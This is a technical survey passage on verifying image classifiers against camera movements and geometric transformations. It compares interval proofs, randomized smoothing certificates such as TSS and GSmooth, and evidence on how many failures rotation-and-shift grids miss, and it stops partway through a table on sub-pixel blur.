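Turning a camera doesn't simply rotate or shift its picture. Seen from the side, the far edge of a traffic sign looks shorter than the near edge. For a flat object, a *homography* describes this change exactly. It calculates the new position from the old one (u, v) with a fraction:

$$u' = \frac{H_{11}u + H_{12}v + H_{13}}{H_{31}u + H_{32}v + H_{33}},$$

and v′ in the same way. The denominator accounts for depth.

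Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise linear method to these transformations in 2026. No Lipschitz constant exists where the denominator reaches zero, because the source position changes infinitely fast there. For the cameras in their tests, this happens only at sideways turns of 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they wanted to verify. Within those ranges, they worked out the steepest possible change for each pixel by hand.

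They also improved the search for violations. For plain rotations over a 5-degree range, the new search took 89% less time than Batten and colleagues' version on CIFAR-10 and 92% less on MNIST. At 20 degrees, it took only 40% less time on CIFAR-10, but the bounds were 7% tighter.

Durand and colleagues then tested networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage of cases they proved safe. GTSRB is a dataset of images of German traffic signs.

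| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning the picture), 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways), 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |

A single enclosure covered each range, so the results depend heavily on the range's width. For yaw on MNIST, the proved share was 76% for a range of 1 degree, 25% for 5 degrees and 0% for 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues suggest splitting the range as the usual remedy. The method also assumes a flat, unobstructed scene and a camera with known lens distortion.

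In many scenes, objects move separately. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) studied networks that steer a simulated machine using only pictures of it. One machine, Acrobot, has two linked arms. The first rotates around a fixed point, and the second rotates while moving with the end of the first. Estornell and colleagues used DeepG to enclose each arm's picture separately, then combined the pictures with masks that mark which pixels belong to which arm.

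If the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's is between 10 and 13, the method computes an enclosure of every picture the controller might receive. A verifier turns this enclosure into a range of possible control actions, and the machine's equations of motion turn those into a range of possible next positions. The procedure then repeats from that range. It produced useful limits several steps ahead for Acrobot and two other standard control problems, with pictures of up to 100 by 100 pixels. But the limits became looser with every step, because each new enclosure must cover the slack in the previous one. The method also needs exact equations of motion and a scene that divides cleanly into objects, so it suits simulations better than real machines.

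### A failed proof is not a found failure

A failed proof may mean only that the enclosure was too loose. Yang and colleagues' steering network, which estimates a car's steering angle from a camera picture, is an extreme case. After ordinary training, its average error was about 6 degrees. But when the picture could rotate by up to 2 degrees, FGV's limits on the network's answer spanned 180 degrees, the whole range of possible answers, so they gave no information about what the network would do. After certified training, the limits were 5.4 degrees apart on average.

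Even a verifier's counterexample may not be a real failure. VENUS can return a picture in the enclosure that the network gets wrong but no transformation can produce, and Batten and colleagues still count the original image as "falsified". On a small digit network under shear, VENUS verified 20% of images and falsified 80% with single linear bounds, and verified 26% and falsified 74% with piecewise bounds. A real failure can't disappear when the enclosure becomes tighter, so if both runs used the same 50 images, at least three of those first counted as falsified were robust. To confirm a failure, the tester has to find a parameter value that produces the picture and run the network on the result.

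The zeros for traffic signs need the same caution, because the verifier ran out of time without reaching an answer on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases across all six camera movements tested. Durand and colleagues read the zeros as evidence of systematic weaknesses. Other work shows that these networks are fragile under pixel changes, so real failures are plausible, but the missing proofs can't show how many there are.

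### Objections and replies

One objection is that the proofs work only for small networks. The largest in DeepG's tests had 558,000 neurons and classified just 40.2% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. The usual reply is that the bounds on the transformed images don't depend on the network, so better verifiers can use the same bounds. In the tests on this network, DeepG took about 25 seconds per image to calculate the bounds, and the verifier took 1,652 seconds to use them. Progress on larger images has been limited. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG proved 18% of images safe under rotations of up to 5 degrees, for a network with 59% accuracy on unmodified images.

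The need for specially trained networks is a related problem. Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit network in several ways and tested it on shifts of up to 2 pixels:

| Training | Accuracy | Failures found | Proved by DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random shifts | 99.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Pixel attacks | 98.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Random shifts and pixel attacks | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |

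Random shifts removed most of the failures that the attack could find, but about half the images remained undecided. Adding pixel attacks made the network less sensitive to small changes in individual pixels, and therefore to slack in the enclosure. A developer who controls the training can accept this requirement, sometimes with only a modest loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 rotations, certified training gave 80.5% ordinary accuracy, compared with 83.7% for training on rotated pictures alone. Changing the training doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a finished network.

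The proofs also depend on an exact description of the renderer. Durand and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images with yaw of up to 2.5 degrees. They proved 34% of the images safe with black padding and 42% when they filled the gaps by repeating or reflecting the picture's edge. They had to correct a half-pixel offset to get exact rates of change. DeepG's correction fails with nearest-neighbour rendering, where pixel values jump. A tester can calculate a new enclosure for each renderer, but only if they know how it works. When a real camera turns, it records a new picture with its own blur and noise, which a proof about bilinear interpolation doesn't cover.

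Software that stores the finished picture in whole brightness levels can also change each pixel by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is twice the allowance of 0.001 in the Super-DeepG example, so the original bounds may not contain the stored picture. Widening them by 0.002 on each side fixes this and may reduce the proved share only slightly. In DeepG's precision test, that share was 97.8% when the bounds were 0.006 apart on average and 96.5% when they were 0.010 apart.

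The second gap comes from rounding, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round after almost every operation. A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. To cover the deployed network, it must also allow for rounding on the computer that will run the network. These errors are usually tiny, so they matter mainly for images with a margin close to zero and for networks deliberately built to exploit them.

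## The view that the classifier should be smoothed over the parameters

Proofs about an ordinary network often fail because its answer may change sharply between two similar pictures. *Randomized smoothing* instead uses a vote whose result changes slowly by construction. A program makes many copies of a picture, alters each at random, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The method uses only the network's answers, so the network can have any size or design. The original version adds random noise to every pixel. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) instead varies the parameters of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation.

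### A vote over brightness shifts

Suppose the program adds a random brightness shift β to each copy of a cat picture. The shifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 40 levels, so about two thirds of them lie between −40 and 40. The network classifies 90% of the copies as "cat".

Suppose someone brightens the picture by α levels before the vote. The copies then have total shifts of α + β, so the vote runs over the same family of pictures, but the brighter ones appear more often. This lowers the share of correct votes most if all the network's failures lie at the bright end. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.282 standard deviations about one time in ten, so these failures would start at a shift of 1.282 × 40 ≈ 51.3 levels. The share of correct votes is then Φ((51.3 − α)/40), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls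 below z.

| Brightening α (levels) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 51.3 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share of "cat" votes | 90% | 78% | 61% | 50% | 41% |

No other arrangement of the failures can do more harm, by a standard statistical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The majority therefore stays with "cat" for every shift of less than 51.3 levels in either direction, with no gaps between tested values. The general formula for this radius is

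$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where p_A is a lower limit on the share of votes for the top answer and p_B an upper limit on the share for any other. The example has p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1.

A program can only estimate these shares from a sample. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the answer "cat", the true share is at least 89.7% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks slightly to 50.6 levels. With the same 90% share in a sample of only 100 copies, the lower limit falls to 77.5% and the radius to about 30 levels.

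*TSS* used 100,000 copies of each image for brightness. On ImageNet, it certified 70.0% of the test images for shifts of up to 40% of the brightness scale, and the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 72.2%.

### Why the argument fails for rotation

The brightness argument depends on two shifts in a row being the same as one larger shift:

$$T_\beta(T_\alpha(x)) = T_{\alpha+\beta}(x).$$

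Even brightness satisfies this only if the software doesn't cut values off at 0 and 255. With the cut-off, a pixel at level 200 that goes up by 100 and then down by 100 ends at 155 instead of 200. *TSS* certifies brightness changes without the cut-off. It also treats whole-pixel shifts with mirrored borders as adding up in this way, but strictly, shifts add up only if the picture wraps around. With mirrored borders, a column that leaves the frame doesn't come back with the opposite shift.

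Interpolation breaks the rule for rotation, so turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once. The same effect occurs when shifting a row of five pixels, 0, 0, 100, 0, 0. Under bilinear rendering, moving it half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 50, 50, 0, and a second half-pixel move gives 0, 0, 25, 50, 25. A single move of one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 100, 0, which is much sharper.

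If someone has already rotated a picture, the vote therefore uses twice-rotated copies instead of the once-rotated copies used for the original. Because the two sets of copies differ, the vote shares for the original no longer limit the shares for the rotated picture.

### Absorbing the interpolation error with noise

Fischer and colleagues measure the difference between rotating twice and rotating once,

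$$\varepsilon = T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x),$$

and look for a number E that its size doesn't exceed. Size here means the straight-line distance between two images, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. They then make the classifier insensitive to any change smaller than E, so that it can't tell the two pictures apart.

This takes two nested votes. For each random angle, the program adds random noise to the pixels of many copies of the image and takes a vote among them. The radius formula applies to this inner vote too, with σ as the strength of the pixel noise and r as a distance between images. If r is at least E, the result counts as one vote in the outer vote over angles. Otherwise it counts as an error. On ImageNet, E was 1.20 and the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, so r had to be at least 2.4 standard deviations, which requires at least 99.2% of the noisy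 copies to get the same answer.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how one obtains E, and Fischer and colleagues offer three versions. BaseSPT ignores the interpolation error and skips the inner vote, so its guarantee is only heuristic, but it still works well as a defence. The researchers rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees, choosing the worst of 100 random angles for the ordinary network. That network classified 56% of the rotated pictures correctly, while the vote classified 76% correctly. The 76% probably overstates the vote's worst-case accuracy, because nobody searched for the angles that are worst for the vote.

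DistSPT gives a distributional guarantee. It estimates E from training images and checks on 1,000 sampled images how often the bound holds. In the tests, the bound held for at least 99% of images, with 99.9% confidence. The certificate is therefore valid for a randomly chosen image with that probability, but a user can't tell which images are the exceptions.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network alone | Correct with a certificate | Median certified angle |
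|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 44.9° |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 56% | 25.4° |
| Restricted ImageNet (10 classes) | 84% | 73% | 30° |
| ImageNet | 32% | 23% | 16.2° |

These percentages include certificates for small angles, so they are higher than certified accuracy over the full range of 30 degrees. On Restricted ImageNet, a quarter of the certificates cover about 12 degrees or less, which leaves at most 55% of the images certified for the full range. On ImageNet, fewer than 6% of the images are. For both datasets, Fischer and colleagues replaced the bound over all angles with the largest error among ten random angles, because the full calculation was too slow. Those certificates therefore hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random, a much weaker guarantee than robustness at the worst angle.

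IndivSPT gives a guarantee for an individual picture, for use by a service that receives a picture someone may already have rotated and has no access to the original. This is awkward because, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains, a smoothing guarantee applies to the clean input around which the program computed it. IndivSPT therefore works out a range for every pixel of every original that could have produced the received picture, and bounds the interpolation error over all of them. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, the vote was right on 98% of the attacked pictures, and the method certified 76% of those. Each took about 46 seconds. A tester with a labelled test set already has the originals and doesn't need IndivSPT.

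### Combining smoothing with a fine grid

For rotation, *TSS* drops the vote over angles altogether. It tests a grid of angles θ₁, θ₂, … and at each one takes a vote over pixel noise. The vote at θᵢ gives a distance Rᵢ within which the answer can't change. If every rotated picture in the range lies within that distance of a picture on the grid, the whole range is safe:

$$\max_\theta \min_i \lVert T_\theta(x) - T_{\theta_i}(x)\rVert \;<\; \min_i R_i.$$

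This is the same argument as the earlier one for a grid with a Lipschitz constant, but here the vote limits how fast the classifier can change. If the picture changes by at most v per degree, the grid spacing must be less than 2R/v degrees, where R is the smallest of the distances.

In one CIFAR-10 test, the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and each vote used up to 10,000 noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, the allowance for sampling error limits R to about 0.15. With the worst-case limit of about 18 per degree for CIFAR-10 pictures, the grid spacing would have to be below 0.017 degrees.

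That limit is a worst case, so *TSS* measures each picture instead. It renders the picture at many more angles between every two grid angles, calculates how far each rendering is from those at the two neighbouring grid angles, and adds a Lipschitz allowance for the angles in between. It doesn't need to run the network on these extra renderings. The table shows the effect on certified accuracy for rotations of up to 10 degrees combined with brightness shifts of up to 10%.

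| Grid angles | Spacing | Angles rendered per gap | Average distance bound | Certified, noise 0.05 | Certified, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 0.036° | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 0.036° | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 0.36° | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 0.36° | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 3.4% |

The largest possible R is about 0.15 for the weaker noise and 0.36 for the stronger. These limits explain the pattern. At a spacing of 0.36 degrees, the average bound is at least 0.322, so the weaker noise certifies almost nothing. The usual grid's spacing of 2 degrees is more than five times as coarse. The first two rows use the same grid, so the extra renderings raised the certified share from 42.0% to 70.2% only by removing slack from the bound.

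Checking one picture at 556 angles, with 10,000 copies per angle, could take 5.56 million runs of the network. The program usually needs far fewer because it moves to the next angle once R is large enough and stops checking the picture at the first angle that fails.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet rotations of up to 30 degrees, *TSS* reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on 500 test images, while accuracy under attack was 37.8%. The chance of wrongly certifying an image is at most 0.1% across all its grid angles combined. The expected number of wrong certificates among the 500 images is therefore at most 0.5, so the choice of test images is a larger source of uncertainty.

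The price was ordinary accuracy. The smoothed classifier got 46.2% of untouched images right, compared with 74.4% for a standard network of the same design. Under attack the standard network still scored 37.0%, so smoothing brought a certificate but hardly any improvement in measured robustness. The strength of the noise involves a trade-off:

| Standard deviation of the pixel noise | Accuracy on untouched images | Certified accuracy |
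|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

More noise gives a larger R for the same vote share, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

On CIFAR-10, *TSS* certified 70.6% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for up to 30. DeepG, run on its own smaller networks, reached 62.5% and 10.6%. All the *TSS* rotation figures are for images in which everything outside the largest centred circle, about a fifth of a square image, is blacked out. This removes the corners, where padding would matter, but the certificates don't cover a classifier that takes the whole image as input.

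### Later results

*DeformRS* (2021) smooths over the rotation angle and reports an ImageNet result for rotation 6% above that of *TSS* (Li and colleagues). The two certificates may not be equivalent. A vote over angles covers a single combined rotation of the original picture, but covering a picture that someone has already rotated also requires a bound on the interpolation error.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, wanted one method for transformations that have no convenient formula. They trained a second network to imitate the transformation. It encodes the parameter and the picture separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum into a picture. The classifier then votes over random parameters, with strength σ₁, and over extra noise inside the imitating network, with strength σ₂. The certified radius is

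$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2M}, \qquad M = \max\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{D^2}{\sigma_2^2}}.$$

D measures how far the transformation is from adding up the way brightness changes do. If D is zero, the formula reduces to the one for brightness. Otherwise the radius shrinks, but increasing the extra noise makes up for some of the loss.

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, Hao and colleagues certified 65.6%, five points less than *TSS*, whose bound is designed for rotation. An ordinary network scored 65.4% under attack in their test, so its robust accuracy was at most that, slightly below the certified figure. The main gain was in transformations that earlier methods couldn't certify, with 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. These certificates also depend on a bound on the imitating network's error. Hao and colleagues report no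 ImageNet results.

The closest work from 2025 and 2026 uses random movements to improve accuracy under attack and doesn't produce new rotation certificates. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) applies small shifts or rotations to a picture and combines the network's internal features. Both kinds of movement made a ResNet-50 more resistant to pixel attacks on ImageNet, but shifts worked better in the stronger settings, and rotations needed interpolation, which can add artefacts. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates radar images of an object from new viewpoints and takes a vote over them. With equal numbers of copies, this resisted attacks much better than pixel noise and also improved accuracy on unattacked images.

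### Limits of the guarantee

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that the certificate applies to the vote and not to the network inside it. In the brightness example, the network could misclassify the cat at every shift between −1 and 1 level, including the untouched picture. That would affect only 2% of the votes, so the certificate for shifts of up to 51.3 levels could still hold. A tester therefore can't find out what a grid missed on an ordinary network by certifying a smoothed version of it, and the certificate is only useful if the developer deploys the vote.

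Running the smoothed classifier takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says a certificate usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. Rotation multiplies this by the number of angles, and *TSS* needed about 39 minutes per ImageNet picture. A prediction without a certificate can use fewer copies, but a small sample may give the wrong majority when the vote is close.

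The network must also cope with the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary networks aren't robust to Gaussian noise. The usual remedy, which *TSS* used, is to train on noisy images.

Combined transformations remain difficult to certify. Some combinations reduce to a single change, and *TSS* certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against a mixture of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast. It also reached 26.8% for rotation with brightness by voting over both pixel noise and brightness. But Fischer and colleagues note that a rotation combined with a shift often doesn't add up parameter by parameter, even before interpolation. Turning a picture and then moving it to the right gives a different result from moving it and then turning it, because in the second case the turn also changes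 the direction of the movement. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, whose General Lipschitz framework is for transformations that reduce to a single change, also describe combinations as harder to certify than pixel noise.

Sampling all the parameters as finely as *TSS* samples the angle would avoid this problem but take far too many votes. In the running example, a spacing of 0.036 degrees means about 1,700 angles. Each step moves an average pixel by about 0.008 pixels, and shifts spaced that finely would need roughly 780 values in each direction. The grid would have about a billion points for a single CIFAR-10 picture, and each would need its own vote.

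## How often failures fall between grid points

Proofs for a joint rotation and shift take so much computation that most testers will use a grid anyway. How much they can rely on it depends on how many failures it misses. Yang and colleagues measured this most directly by testing nine networks on the usual grid of 775 rotations and shifts, and then on a grid of 7,500 points over the same ranges.

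### From 775 points to 7,500

The finer grid has 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle. Its points are about 0.67 pixels and 0.81 degrees apart, compared with 1.5 pixels and 2 degrees on the usual grid. The networks were trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. Each dataset was used with three training methods, all of which pick the worst of ten random movements of every training image. One method trains on the moved images alone, another trains on both the moved and the untouched images, and the third adds a penalty when the network's outputs for an image's moved and untouched versions differ.

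| Dataset | Training images | 775 points | 7,500 points | Drop | Drop as a share of images that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Moved and untouched | 88.83% | 88.02% | 0.81 | 0.9% |
| SVHN | Moved only | 89.75% | 89.29% | 0.46 | 0.5% |
| SVHN | Both, with penalty | 92.17% | 91.79% | 0.38 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Moved and untouched | 68.14% | 65.69% | 2.45 | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Moved only | 70.35% | 68.28% | 2.07 | 2.9% |
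| CIFAR-10 | Both, with penalty | 75.89% | 74.58% | 1.31 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Moved and untouched | 35.93% | 33.62% | 2.31 | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Moved only | 38.21% | 36.04% | 2.17 | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both, with penalty | 49.30% | 47.95% | 1.35 | 2.7% |

Yang and colleagues kept the smaller grid to save computation. That was reasonable for comparing training methods, because both grids rank the three methods in the same order on every dataset. The last column matters more for judging whether a particular image is safe. On the weakest CIFAR-100 network, at least one in sixteen of the images that passed the usual grid had a failure elsewhere in the parameter space.

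The true number is probably higher, because the finer grid doesn't contain the coarser one. If both grids space their values evenly across the full range, they share only the shifts of −3 and 3 pixels and the angles of −30, 0 and 30 degrees, which gives 12 common points out of 775. An image can therefore fail on the coarse grid and pass on the fine one, and each such image cancels out one that did the opposite when the drop in accuracy is calculated. In a test set of 10,000 images, a drop of 2.31 points is 231 images. If 100 images failed only on the coarse grid, then the coarse grid missed 331 images that failed on the fine one.

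A nested grid would have avoided this problem with fewer points. Halving every step of the usual grid gives 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 combinations, including the original 775, so every additional failure would lower the measured accuracy.

The drops look more alike when compared with the number of failures. The CIFAR-10 network trained on both moved and untouched images classifies 93.44% of untouched images correctly. The usual grid lowers this by 25.3 percentage points and the finer grid by 27.8, so the usual grid found 91% as many failures as the finer one. For the seven networks whose published figures agree from table to table, the ratio is between 91% and 94%, which means the finer grid found 6 to 10% more failures, whether the network was fragile or fairly robust. However, all of these networks were trained on rotated and shifted images, and the ratio could be quite different for a network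 that wasn't.

It is also unclear how many failures the 7,500 points missed. The finer grid's cells are 12.5 times smaller in volume than the coarser grid's, and about 2.3 times narrower in each direction. If the number of missed failures shrinks in proportion to the volume, the same CIFAR-10 network would lose only another 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on an infinitely fine grid. If it shrinks in proportion to the width, the network would lose another 1.9 percentage points, almost as much as it lost in the first refinement. These are rough guesses, and choosing between them would require testing a third grid.

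### Failing angles come in scattered pieces

The number of failures a grid misses depends on the shape of the regions where the classifier fails. Engstrom and colleagues found scattered failing angles on photographs, and their plots for 50 random CIFAR-10 images and 50 random MNIST images show the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues drew similar plots for 100 CIFAR-10 images and compared training methods. The failing angles were more fragmented when the network trained on both moved and untouched images without a penalty than when it trained on the moved images alone or with the penalty added. This held whether the network trained on one random movement per image or on the worst of ten.

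The training method with the most fragmented failures also has the largest drop in the table on all three datasets. This does not establish that fragmentation makes a grid miss more, because the method also produces the most failures overall, and its extra failures do not consistently make up a larger share of the total than they do for other methods. In addition, the plots show only rotations, while the drops come from rotations and shifts together.

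In fact, scattered failures can be easier to find. Suppose an image fails in several ranges of angle, each half a degree wide, and the grid tests every 2 degrees. Each range has a one in four chance of containing a grid angle. If the positions of the ranges are unrelated, the grid misses all k of them with probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac{0.5}{2}\right)^k = 0.75^k.$$

The chance that the grid misses every failing range is 75% for one range, 42% for three and 10% for eight. The grid therefore has many chances to catch an image with many narrow failing ranges, and the images it misses are mainly those that fail in only a tiny part of the search range.

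Such images may be common on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues found that 74% of the digits the standard network normally gets right fail at one or more of the 775 grid points, but only about 10% fail at a fifth or more of them. Nearly two thirds of the digits therefore fail somewhere on the grid, but at less than a fifth of its points.

A random rotation and shift fools the MNIST network 5.8% of the time, and at least 74% of digits can be fooled, since that many fail on the grid. A digit that can be fooled is therefore misclassified at less than about 8% of settings on average. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives about 40%. The grid could also miss more failures on the MNIST network, because that network classifies a much larger share of its images correctly at every grid point.

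A tester can judge whether the grid is likely to be missing failures by counting the images that fail at exactly one grid point. If an image's failing region is so small that it has a one in four chance of containing a grid point, the grid misses about three such images for every one it finds. Many images with a single failure are therefore a reason to refine the grid, but if a network's fragile images all fail at dozens of points, it probably has few hidden failures.

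### Setting the grid against a certificate

If a certificate's lower limit on robust accuracy is close to the grid's upper limit, few failures can lie between the grid points. Wang and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks released with *TSS* on a grid of 2,000 angles. Accuracy was 74.8% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 66.4% for up to 30 degrees. The certified accuracies in *TSS* are 70.6% and 63.6%, which seems to leave gaps of only 4.2 and 2.8 points.

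However, the two sets of figures probably describe different classifiers. The certificates apply to a majority vote over noisy copies of each picture. Wang and colleagues don't mention adding noise, and their running times suggest that they didn't. Their search tool, GeoRobust, made 244 tests per image on these networks in about 0.74 seconds. If each test had been a vote over 10,000 copies, one graphics card would have had to run a network with about a hundred layers 2.4 million times in that period, which is far too many. A vote over just a few copies would have been possible, but the certificates wouldn't apply to that classifier.

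A network and its smoothed version can differ greatly in robustness. *TSS* compares its results with those of VeriVis, which enumerates every distinct picture. For whole-pixel shifts of up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, VeriVis proved 65.0% of images robust, while the smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 80.8%. A complete enumeration can't give a lower figure than a valid certificate for the same classifier and shifts, so VeriVis was presumably run on the network without smoothing. If so, the smoothed version was almost 16 points more robust.

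*TSS* ran attacks on the smoothed classifiers themselves, which allows a sound comparison. The table lists the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks next to the certified accuracy.

| Test | Under attack | Certified | Gap | Gap as a share of images that survived the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 98.2% | 97.4% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 76.4% | 70.6% | 5.8 | 7.6% |
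| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 67.0% | 58.8% | 8.2 | 12.2% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 37.8% | 30.4% | 7.4 | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 10.0 | 27.5% |

The last column is the largest possible share of surviving images with a failure that the attacks missed, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. This upper bound is about one in a hundred on MNIST and one in four or five on ImageNet. Some of the ImageNet gap comes from slack in the certificates, like the slack that extra renderings removed on CIFAR-10.

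These attacks used random starting points instead of a grid, and *TSS* reports how accuracy fell as the number of starting points grew. The table shows results for the simplest attack, which takes the worst of several random settings.

| Classifier | 10 draws | 20 draws | 50 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, rotation up to 30° | 31.6% | 27.4% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed, rotation up to 30° | 71.8% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
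| ImageNet, ordinary, shifts up to 100 pixels | 55.8% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, smoothed, shifts up to 100 pixels | 70.0% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

Going from 10 draws to 100 lowers the accuracy of the ordinary networks by about 10 points, but that of the smoothed ones by less than 3. This would be expected if smoothing removes narrow failing regions and leaves wide ones that are easy to hit. A result on a smoothed classifier is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a search misses on an ordinary one. The ordinary ImageNet network was still losing accuracy at 100 draws, which isn't surprising, as there are over 31,000 whole-pixel shifts within 100 pixels.

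The gradient attack, which follows the slope from each starting point, helped only when there were few starting points. With 10 starts, it reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 25.2%, while 10 random draws reduced it to 31.6%. With 100 starts, it reduced accuracy to 23.2%, but random draws reduced it further.

For networks without smoothing, the interval proofs for rotation alone give the narrowest brackets. They left at most one image in 100 undecided on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. None of these results gives a bracket this narrow for joint rotation and shift on the 775-point grid.

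### GeoRobust against a grid search

GeoRobust offers another check on a grid because it tests more densely where the margin is low. For a single parameter, this makes little difference. In the CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests, Wang and colleagues let it cut the range into thirds up to five times, which gives 3⁵ = 243 intervals. It made 244 tests on average, so it tested practically every interval, as an even grid would. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the angles were about 0.25 degrees apart, compared with 0.03 degrees on the 2,000-point grid.

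In all five tests, three on CIFAR-10 and two on MNIST, the share of images that GeoRobust "verified" equaled the accuracy on the 2,000-point grid. GeoRobust estimates lower limits on the margin and doesn't prove them, but here it apparently didn't verify images that a much finer grid would have rejected. For one parameter, a spacing of a quarter of a degree may therefore be enough on networks that, like these, were trained on noisy and transformed images.

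The differences appear when several parameters vary. Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with random draws and grids on a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier that gets 74% of untouched images right. They used the same ranges as the 18-classifier benchmark, with shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction.

| Movement | GeoRobust, "verified" | Random draws | Grid | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
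| Rotation | 58% | 58% | 58% | 2,000 |
| Scaling | 59% | 59% | 59% | 2,000 |
| Shifts | 57% | 57% or 59% | 59% | 5,000 |
| Rotation and scaling | 54% | 56% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Rotation and shifts | 46% | 51% | 49% | 10,000 |
| Scaling and shifts | 57% | 60% | 57% | 10,000 |
| All three | 46% | 49% | 46% | 100,000 |

For shifts alone, GeoRobust reports 57% and the grid 59%. GeoRobust's figure leaves out images that it could neither fool nor verify, so it could be lower even if GeoRobust found no failures between the grid points. All the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests a test of 100 images and a gap of two. Two undecided images would be enough to explain that gap, and GeoRobust left a much larger share undecided on the benchmark's ResNet50.

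Another result supports this. Wang and colleagues counted how often each method found a margin at least as low as the lowest one on the grid. GeoRobust did slightly worse on shifts than on the other movements, which they suggest may be due to distortion from bilinear interpolation. If its search was weaker on shifts, it is less likely to have found real failures there that the grid missed.

The random draws don't settle whether the 5,000-point grid missed any failures, because the paper reports that they left 57% of images correct in its appendix but 59% in the main text. Every failure the draws find is real, so if the 57% figure is right, at least two images must have failures that the grid missed. If the 59% figure is right, the draws provide no evidence of missed failures.

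Thousands of random tests can miss failures. An image that fails under shifts alone must also fail when scaling is allowed, since the scale can stay at 1. The grid search over shifts found that 41 of the 100 images failed either at some shift or before any shift. With scaling added, 6,000 random draws found only 40, so they missed at least one image, or three if the appendix figure for shifts is correct.

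For all three movements together, GeoRobust's 46% matches the result of a 100,000-point grid, but GeoRobust used about 77 times fewer tests, roughly 1,300 per image. This comparison may overstate its efficiency, because the 46% again leaves out undecided images and the grid may have found more actual failures. The number of images GeoRobust fooled would allow a fair comparison. The grid also isn't especially fine: if all four parameters have the same number of values, each has about 18, and the shifts are 2.6 pixels apart.

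### Blur from fractions of a pixel

A step much smaller than the grid spacing can change a classifier's answer partly because it changes the sharpness of the picture. Bilinear rendering blurs a picture most when it shifts it by half a pixel. Stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0 and 100 then turn into an even grey of 50. For a sideways shift by a fraction f of a pixel and a regular wave pattern that repeats every P pixels, the share of contrast that survives is

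$$\sqrt{1-4f(1-f)\sin^2(\pi/P)}.$$

| Pattern repeats every | Whole-pixel shift | Quarter-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
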